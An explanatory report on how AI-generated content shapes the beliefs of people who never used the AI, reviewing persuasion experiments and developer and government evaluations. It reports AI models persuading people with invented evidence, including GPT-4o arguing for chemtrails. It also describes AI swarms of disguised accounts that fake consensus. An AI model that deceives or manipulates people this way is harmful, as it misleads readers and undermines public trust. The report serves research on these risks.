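# How AI influences beliefs when people pass its content on

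## How AI content reaches people who never spoke to the AI

Secondhand AI influence is a change in someone's beliefs caused by AI output that reached them through another person. For example, a retired teacher who has never used a chatbot might doubt a vaccine because a neighbour forwarded her a chatbot's answer about it. Or a columnist she has read for years might have an AI draft a column that raises the same doubt, and she would have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

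Many people encounter AI output without seeking it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, says that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content each day, including on social media. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) calls it "incidental exposure" when people come across health information without looking for it, and warns that generative AI makes harmful material of this kind much cheaper to produce.

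Most experiments on AI persuasion are conversation tests, in which a person talks with an AI told to persuade them and researchers measure how far that person's opinion moves. That movement is the direct effect. The person may afterwards post, send or say something that changes what other people believe, and this further change is the secondhand effect. A conversation test normally ends before a secondhand effect can happen.

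### Four routes

People can pass AI output on to others in at least four ways, which differ in what the reader knows about the source and how much of the AI's wording remains.

| Route | What the reader usually knows about the source | How much of the AI's wording survives |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting: a person passes on AI output unchanged | Often that an AI wrote it, if the post names or shows the chatbot | All of it, or a chosen excerpt |
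| Publishing as one's own: a person puts their name to AI-drafted text | The person's name only | Nearly all, unless the person edits heavily |
| Retelling: a person repeats what a chatbot told them | The person, and the AI only if the person mentions it | Probably little; the claim may outlive the arguments |
| Resharing: someone makes AI content for posting and strangers spread it | The account that shared it last | All of it, since a reshare copies the original |

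Reposting is the simplest case. Someone asks a chatbot whether a proposed tax would hurt pensioners and pastes the answer into a family group chat. Something similar already happens in public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that social media users summon AI into political debates. The chatbot replies in the thread, where everyone following can read an answer they did not request. Those readers can see the question, but the family may see only the answer. The sender can also shape the message without editing it, by asking three times and pasting only the most agreeable answer.

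When people publish AI-drafted text as their own, readers are not told that an AI was involved. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, show how little of the AI's text writers change. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions (one was that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccination), listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph defending their view. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time. Most of the edits were minor, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited versions (1 means identical).

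People can pass on an AI's reasons as well as its wording. In some cases the model received only the writer's rating, a number between 0 and 100, so the reasons in the paragraph also came from the model. A reader would take them for the writer's own. It is less certain how far this carries over to daily life, because the participants had little at stake in the text. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with a job or reputation at stake may edit more, but they also point to AI writing in parliamentary speeches and major news outlets, where the stakes are fairly high.

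People who retell what an AI told them put it in their own words. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control behaviour. After a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. If the participant had told a colleague about chemtrails between the two conversations, the colleague would have heard a summary, perhaps two sentences long, with most of the evidence missing and anything the participant cared to add. In the study's first three experiments, the AI made about a dozen concretely checkable claims per conversation that were relevant to the participant's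 theory, and few people could repeat that many in casual conversation.

The fourth experiment in the series comes closer to observing this step. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before the conversation and another afterward, and said how likely they would be to share each. They did not have to publish the posts, because Costello and colleagues did not want to spread conspiracy theories. The experiment therefore shows what people would write and how likely they think they would be to share it, but it did not measure the beliefs of anyone reading the posts.

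AI content can spread through resharing even when the AI has not persuaded its user of anything. One person can generate a picture for an audience of strangers, and everyone who passes it on may take it for an ordinary photograph. In December 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories identified a picture of a US airport security agent working in a veil as AI-generated (*FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport*, 2026). Some weeks earlier, it had fact-checked an AI image of an old couple standing in their underwear near masked rioters (*FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing*, 2026). That image illustrated an unconfirmed story about a robbery in Paris, so a reader could learn that the picture was fake and still not know whether the robbery had happened.

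This last route may involve no conversation with a chatbot at all. In that case, even a well-designed conversation test has no direct effect to measure.

The routes also combine. Someone might repeat a chatbot's claim in a post that a second AI drafts, and strangers might then reshare the post. Even a curious reader would then struggle to tell which parts came from a machine.

### The two-step flow of communication

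Sociologists studied a version of this problem when radio was the new medium. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 US presidential campaign to learn what shaped their choices. They found that other people influenced those choices more than the press or radio did. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they proposed that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", people whose views on a subject influence those around them, and then to people who follow the subject less closely. This is called the two-step flow of communication. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), based on interviews with some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about who and what had influenced them.

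Two years later, in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz (1957) reviewed the studies that had tested the hypothesis and concluded that they largely supported it but had also refined it considerably. One refinement was that most opinion leaders, although they read and listened more than their neighbours, were also influenced mainly by other people, so there could easily be more than two steps.

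Critics also distinguished hearing about something from being convinced of it. People often learn news straight from a broadcast. In one study that the sociologist Everett Rogers cited, two-thirds of respondents credited the mass media with making them aware of the matter in question. The two-step flow is much weaker as an account of how information first spreads, but it could still explain how people make up their minds, since a person can hear the news directly and still wait to see what a trusted friend thinks of it.

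The model fits AI reasonably well if the chatbot takes the place of the radio and the chatbot's user takes the place of the opinion leader. The user may add the trust of people who know them, which the chatbot lacks. One large difference is that chatbot conversations are usually private. A sceptical neighbour in 1940 could have listened to the same radio speech, but a chatbot user's neighbour has only the user's word for what the AI said and how it argued. The model fits resharing least well. An airport photo from an unknown account has no trusted friend vouching for it, and its influence probably depends more on how many people see it.

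### Exposure and persuasiveness

Exposure is how many people see a piece of content, and how often. Persuasiveness is how far the content moves the average person who sees it. Total influence depends on both, and if either is zero there is no influence at all. To take invented numbers, a post that shifts its average reader by 10 points on a 100-point scale of belief and reaches 100 people produces 1,000 points of change in all. A post that shifts its average reader by a single point and reaches a million people produces a thousand times as much. (The multiplication is only rough. It assumes that the people reached respond like the people tested, and that a fifth viewing does as much as the first.)

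Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how persuasive Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines were and how many people saw them, as described in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They showed survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the persuasiveness of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of the vaccine rollout, then combined these predictions with Facebook's own counts of who had seen which links. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports 18,725 participants in the experiments and a Facebook audience of roughly 233 million Americans.

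CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that differences in exposure almost entirely determined the posts' final impact. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions the most per view, but they drew just 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Posts that raised doubts about the vaccine without being false enough to flag did less harm per view but lowered intentions 46 times as much in total, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views. One newspaper headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged posts together.

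The 46-fold figure is a model's estimate and concerns what people intended to do, so the exact number deserves some caution. The general pattern is easier to trust, because a post can move a reader by at most 100 points, and usually moves them by a few, while its audience can range from nobody to tens of millions. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own experiments measure persuasiveness, accept that exposure varies far more across digital content and can therefore matter more for mass persuasion. Persuasiveness still matters, because if AI made every post on a platform twice as persuasive and the audiences stayed the same, total influence would double.

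### How researchers express and test these effects

Persuasion researchers typically ask people to rate how much they agree with a statement, or believe it, on a scale from 0 to 100 points. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theories averaged about 55 points beforehand and rose by an average of 13.6 points when the AI argued in favour. This average could mean that everyone's rating rose by about 14 points, or that a few people's ratings rose much more and the rest didn't change.

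Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 20% of participants would post something before a conversation and 30% would afterwards, the share has risen by 10 percentage points. Percentage points can't be converted into points on a scale, or the reverse. Costello and colleagues count someone as willing to post if their stated likelihood of sharing exceeds 50 out of 100, so the share rises when a participant goes from 45 to 55 but not when one goes from 55 to 95. Hackenburg and colleagues write "pp" for movements on a 0–100 agreement scale, which this report calls points.

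A control group shows what would have happened without the persuasion. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nobody has tried to persuade them in between. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, and counted only change beyond that group's as persuasion. In one of their later studies, Röttger and colleagues similarly had some readers read an off-topic paragraph that took no political stance. Costello and colleagues didn't include such a group because earlier experiments of the same design had found essentially no change among people who talked with the AI about something unrelated.

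Random assignment means choosing by chance who gets the persuasion and who gets the control. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference between them afterwards must come from the persuasion. Random assignment is hard to arrange outside the laboratory. People who follow an account that reposts chatbot answers probably agreed with much of what it posts before they followed it, so a survey showing that they share its views would be weak evidence that the posts changed anyone's mind.

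A conversation test with a control group and random assignment can measure the direct effect well, but its result may misrepresent the effect on a society. The result is too low if each persuaded person persuades several others. It is too high if few people outside a paid study would sit through such a conversation, and those who did would keep their new opinion to themselves. It could also be wrong in a way that no single correction would fix. For example, a chatbot might argue equally well for two opposite claims, while its users are happy to repeat one and embarrassed to repeat the other. The two claims would score equally in the test, but public discussion would still tilt towards the one people were willing to say aloud.

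## What conversation-based persuasion tests measure

Conversation tests measure how far an AI can move the opinion of someone who has agreed to talk with it. Researchers have run them on tens of thousands of people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, and the average effects were mostly between about 2 and 16 points.

### The standard design

Researchers recruit people through a paid survey platform and have them rate a statement. They then randomly assign each person to a control group or to a treatment group, which talks with an AI arguing for the statement. Everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' second ratings.

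Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 52 and the control group 42. The persuasive effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose 2 points without anyone trying to persuade them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), ran the largest tests of this kind, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions for two to ten turns (a turn is one message from the participant and one reply). They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

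The choice of control group affects what the result means. In their later studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the control group a neutral chat with an AI, so the results exclude any effect of simply talking with a chatbot. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or, for one of the two issues, might have seen only a blank page. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had no neutral group in their experiments on national elections. They compared people whose AI favoured one candidate with people whose AI favoured the other, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of persuasion in both directions. It is therefore risky to conclude from the headline figures of different studies that one AI is twice as persuasive as another.

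Participants' expectations vary as well. Lin and colleagues told people they would be talking with a neutral, non-judgemental AI, then explained in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which seems inconsistent with the written procedure. People who think an adviser is neutral may be easier to persuade. They may also be more willing to pass the advice on, but the experiment did not test that.

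### Dense information and post-training

The average effect across the conditions of the 2025 study was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each AI one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some strategies that psychologists favour did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim the AI made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

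Post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the participant's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open-source models they tested. It also made a model small enough for many people to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. By comparison, they estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds about 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a practice known as "microtargeting" that has caused worry for years, added less than half a point.

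The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the AIs' claims were accurate by the study's measure. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims when instructed to pack in information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the AIs more persuasive, because telling a model to invent evidence made it no more convincing. A plausible explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model asked for many facts runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, so a participant who later repeated one at random would have the same chance of passing on an error.

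The study also had some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking with one. A message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved participants by 2.9 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Reading a message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. People who read a reposted chatbot answer are in a similar position, although they can scroll past it, and they may also trust or distrust the person who posted it.

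### The election experiments

Lin and colleagues studied opinions that people may hold more firmly. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0–100 scale. They picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, explained why, and exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI arguing for one of the candidates. The AI received what they had written and could search the internet before replying.

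Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The pro-Harris AI's effect was about four times as large as that of the traditional advertisements researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Effects also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. This pattern makes sense if people are easier to move on subjects they have heard less about, which earlier research on campaigns also found. Almost all Americans must already have known something about Donald Trump by the autumn of 2024.

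Facts made the AI more persuasive here too. In Canada, a conversation with an AI favouring the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the rise was only 2.5 points.

The experiments also measured how likely participants thought they were to vote. Talking with an AI that agreed with them raised Harris supporters' estimates by 2.4 points and Trump supporters' by 2.6 points. These gains are small, but at least half the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, so there was little room for more. The gains also show that a conversation can affect people without changing their opinions. The experiments did not track whether these supporters then tried to recruit anyone else.

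### AI against expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who argue competitively or professionally. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, against a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
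|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Survey workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the 56 debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap narrowed slightly afterward, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

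The AI's lead seems to come from the amount it can write. It sent 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. A person who reposts an AI's long answer keeps this advantage, but someone who recounts the answer aloud probably loses most of it, because the listener hears the case at human speed.

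Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and the researchers accept that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. This limitation is important for secondhand influence because the person who passes on an AI's argument is often a friend or relative.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, participants who had talked with GPT-4o retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect after one month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' US experiment. In the comparison with expert persuaders, a follow-up five to ten months later found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish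 from zero. How much this limits secondhand influence depends on how soon people pass the content on. Someone who posts about a conversation the same evening probably does so while most of the effect remains.

### From opinions to actions

Rating an opinion commits a participant to nothing, so researchers have begun to measure behaviour as well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults and tested whether AI models could persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and accepted updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share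 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation between the two effects (0.05). In the second, they compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Providing information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, though still by 16.2 percentage points. With so few conditions to compare, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Even so, the results give reason not to treat opinion change as a stand-in for action.

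Opinions shifted mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Nobody has shown that posting works like signing, but if it does, an AI could greatly increase the number of posts supporting a cause by prompting its existing supporters to post. A test that measured only opinions would miss most of this increase.

In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

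The person in the conversation does both the signing and the giving. Petition signatures are at least meant to be seen by others, since organisers publicise the total to show that other people care. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone outside the study noticed the signatures, or whether signers sent the petition to friends.

### How governments and developers use these tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, is one of the main producers of this evidence. Its staff co-wrote the 2025 study, the comparison with expert persuaders and the petition study. In *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI calls for monitoring of persuasion in future models and says there is little evidence so far of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale. Its experiments measure only the participants' own opinions and actions.

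The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises seven experiments on AI influence. Six measured only a change in the participant, such as a weaker belief in a conspiracy theory or more errors in a task. The seventh came closer to measuring secondhand influence because it tested the effect on what participants wrote as well as on what they believed. Its 1,506 participants wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

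Bengio and colleagues' evidence about people other than the participants comes from AI companies, which investigated covert influence campaigns that used their products and found little sign that people shared the content widely. These investigations count shares and the experiments measure beliefs, but neither does both. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on the role of systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms.

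The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. Its definition of harmful manipulation mentions targeting large populations, which concerns exposure, and influence through multi-turn exchanges, which a conversation test can measure. The code does not describe a test that tracks a belief from the person who talked with the AI to the next person.

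Companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 policy because it judged the capability too poorly understood. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with the model. Of the three, only Google DeepMind set a level of persuasive ability that would call for a response, and it defined that level by the effect on people who interact with the model.

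### What the design leaves out

In real life, people decide whether to talk with a persuasive AI. Random assignment removes that decision to make the comparison fair, but the result then describes an audience the researchers recruited and paid. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all "a high bar to clear". A campaign would have to do this for each new voter, which affects its cost per persuaded voter. People who choose to talk might also be easier or harder to persuade than survey participants, for example because they are already curious about the subject or already agree with the AI.

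Researchers also know little about what participants do after the session. In the follow-up surveys, participants rated their opinions again or decided about another donation. As far as the published results show, researchers didn't ask whether they had mentioned the conversation to a partner or a colleague, although one extra question would have given a rough answer. The mock social media posts that Costello and colleagues collected are a partial exception.

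The largest omission from these tests is everyone who might hear about the conversation afterwards. The comparison with a control group depends on leaving these people out. If treated participants argued with members of the control group before the second rating, the control group's beliefs would shift too, and the measured effect would shrink. Statisticians call the assumption that this does not happen "no interference". It is a safe assumption in an online study of strangers, but it means that the study is designed to exclude any secondhand effect.

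In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that no human persuader could send text written by an AI. This was sensible because they wanted to know how well humans persuade on their own, but it excluded the case of a person who passes an AI's words to somebody else under their own name.

Communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that these experiments wrongly treat persuasion as a message triggering a change in one person's mind, much as a stimulus triggers a response. Their field has criticised that view for decades. They describe persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and includes changes in how people behave and where they look for information. They also argue that the outcome depends on what people think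 the AI is. In transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed it as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows."

This criticism does not undermine the averages, because random assignment gives a fair estimate of the direct effect whatever participants think of the AI. Wardle and colleagues agree that such experiments remain essential. The criticism matters more when someone applies the averages to a different population, since people who distrust chatbots may respond differently from those who take part in online surveys. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to study four things: how users picture the AI, which human traits they attribute to it, how they think it works, and how well they can judge what it tells them. All four concern the person in the conversation,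 so measuring them could help explain why a participant changed their mind, but would not show whether that participant told anyone else.

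## The case that these tests understate the risk

If people pass on what a persuasive AI tells them, a conversation test measures only part of the AI's influence. Those who think the tests understate the risk also point out that many people never use chatbots, that readers trust their friends, and that a large number of similar posts can look like independent agreement.

People still persuade each other, and some now use AI to do it, so tests that measure only AI's direct effects on its users can miss part of its influence. These tests better fit the forecast in *Artificial Influence*, where Burtell and Woodside (2023) defined AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems change the beliefs of "their users". They thought AI might persuade millions of people directly and at once, whereas earlier campaigns had to persuade some people who then persuaded others. They worried that mass opinion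 could then change too quickly for political institutions to cope. If AI did persuade everyone directly, researchers could add up the direct effects and miss very little.

### Uncounted recipients

A conversation test counts only the person who talked to the AI, but that person may then post something that hundreds of others read. If some participants pass on what the AI told them, and this moves some of the people it reaches in the same direction, the conversations change more minds than the test records.

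Small changes in readers' beliefs can add up to a large total. Going by the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the combined change in two attentive readers of an AI's message would be larger than the change in one person who talks with it. Inattentive readers would change less, but there can be more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation shifts the participant's belief by 10 points, that one participant in five posts about it, and that a post shifts 100 readers by half a point each. The average conversation then produces another 10 points of change among other people (0.2 × 100 × 0.5), so a test that measures only the participant misses half of the total.

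Some researchers who run these tests acknowledge this gap. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India to test whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people on questions of public policy, finance and health. They studied interactions between two parties, and say their results only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies. They also did not assess the risk that people will use AI to produce manipulative content for influence campaigns. Google had already published some of the results in its safety documents for the model, so those documents share the limitation.

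The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evaluations of AI capabilities "may over- or underestimate persuasive effects". Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert persuaders, add that nobody can work out the net effect on society from the effect of a conversation without knowing how often AI persuasion replaces persuasion that people would have encountered anyway. None of these researchers claims that the unmeasured effect is large, and it could turn out to be tiny.

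The argument fails if people keep their new opinions to themselves, and some evidence suggests they do. In the mock-post experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations that made people more confident in a conspiracy theory did little to increase the posts they would share supporting it. Conversations that argued against a theory changed what people would post far more. The tests may therefore understate AI's influence but not its risk, because the people they don't count, who only see what others pass on, might see more corrections than conspiracy theories.

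### People who do not use chatbots

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 51% of US adults never use a chatbot, so AI can reach them mainly through other people and the media. The survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026, put the share at 34% among adults under 30 and 77% among those 65 and over. Two-thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

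Multiplying the result of a conversation test by the number of chatbot users gives an estimate of AI's effect on a country that leaves out any influence users have on non-users. Non-users have children, colleagues and favourite columnists who use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) puts the share of Americans who use one daily at about a quarter, so most non-users probably know somebody who does. The error would be largest for older people, who also vote at higher rates than the young.

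Non-users might even be easier to persuade secondhand than in a conversation with a chatbot. Pew Research Center found that 76% of non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason for not using them. That distrust could protect them from a chatbot, but not when a neighbour repeats its claim without naming the source. Experience with AI may also offer some protection. Costello and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade if they used AI often and easier to persuade if they trusted it more. A non-user who doesn't know a claim came from an AI would have neither that experience nor a reason for distrust. This is an extrapolation, though, because everyone in those experiments knew they were talking with an AI.

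This argument requires that people who don't use chatbots meet AI content through other people often enough for it to affect their beliefs. A sceptic can reply that these non-users increasingly meet it directly. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, and Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026), a guide for marketers, reports Pew's finding that 60% of US adults read them. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of all non-users. Conversation tests don't measure the influence of search summaries either, but that influence isn't secondhand.

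The group of non-users is also shrinking. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), a third of adults used chatbots in 2024, although the survey worded the question slightly differently that year. The argument would weaken if this growth continued, but non-users' plans suggest that many of them won't start using chatbots for a while.

### A friend's name

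Burtell and Woodside cite research from the 1950s by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who found that persuasion depends partly on the communicator's trustworthiness, apparent intentions and affiliations. Burtell and Woodside also suggest that AI might persuade poorly because people often distrust new technology and because an AI has no firsthand experience. For example, it can recommend a restaurant but has never eaten there. When a friend passes on the AI's argument under their own name, they hide both weaknesses. The reader sees the argument coming from someone they know, who seems to want nothing from them and may well have firsthand experience.

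The reader may also assume that the friend has checked the facts. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People who can't tell that an AI has invented evidence are unlikely to remove it before forwarding the answer.

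Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and cite research on friends who texted one another before the 2018 US midterm elections. Röttger and colleagues found that even without a friendship, readers who didn't know AI was involved trusted AI-assisted writers more than unassisted ones and found their text more persuasive.

All this matters only if knowing that a message comes from an AI makes readers more guarded and therefore harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues report that researchers have so far not found AI labels to make messages less persuasive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion about labels and manipulation. If labels don't make AI messages less persuasive, then a message shared by a friend doesn't become more persuasive just because its AI source is hidden. Some conversation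 tests, such as the comparison with expert persuaders, already hide the AI from participants.

This reply addresses only half of the argument. Experiments with labels can measure how much less persuasive a message is when readers know an AI wrote it, but not how much a trusted friend adds by passing it on. The friend's name could also make the message less persuasive, since many people have learned to ignore what certain relatives forward.

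### False consensus

A conversation test normally has one persuader, so it can't measure an effect that depends on many people seeming to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes such an effect. Its 22 authors include David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and Christopher Summerfield, who have also worked on conversation tests. They define a swarm as a group of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. To other users, the accounts look like separate people.

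The argument starts from a claim by Schroeder and colleagues that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Accounts in a swarm could make a view seem to have support on all sides by expressing it in communities that normally disagree. Agreement can also be evidence, because a crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's. But this is true only if its members have judged independently, and accounts with a single operator have not.

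Repeated posts are much stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose a reader puts the odds that a rumour is true at 1 to 100, and thinks people are twice as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. One post doubles the odds to 2 to 100. Ten independent posts double them ten times, to 1,024 to 100, a probability of about 91%. If one operator wrote all ten posts, they should count as one, and the probability should still be about 2%. People don't do this calculation as they read, but most find ten witnesses more convincing than one.

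Readers who believe the false consensus is real may then share the claim themselves. The swarm's influence becomes strictly secondhand only at this point, because its own posts come straight from a disguised AI. The new posts come from real people with real friends, so a platform looking for coordinated fake accounts would have no reason to remove them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the effect could spread this way well beyond the people who saw the original accounts.

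Burtell and Woodside made part of this argument in 2023, when they warned that AI would make it cheaper to run fake accounts that make an idea look popular. They left open whether people would also conform in private conversations with an AI. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested something close to this by adding a second AI to a persuasive chat to play a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI appeared to accept the argument, and less when it did not. The experiment supports the idea that apparent agreement adds to persuasion, although one companion in a chat is very different from a crowd on social media.

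Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content, even if each message is only modestly persuasive. If so, a dangerous system could appear safe when tested on individual messages or conversations.

Schroeder and colleagues also describe harms that a measure of persuasion would miss. If people learn that many of the accounts around them are fake, they may stop trusting the genuine ones and retreat into private groups. Some operators of fake accounts might welcome exposure because it would spread confusion.

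For a false consensus to work, the accounts have to reach people who don't already agree with them, and those people have to take them for separate individuals. The best-known attempt seems to have failed at this. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run a large network of fake Twitter accounts. Schroeder and colleagues themselves report that just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. But cheaper posts don't automatically reach a wider audience, and AI accounts could send more of them to the same 1%. The argument therefore depends on a prediction that AI accounts would be better at winning followers in new communities.

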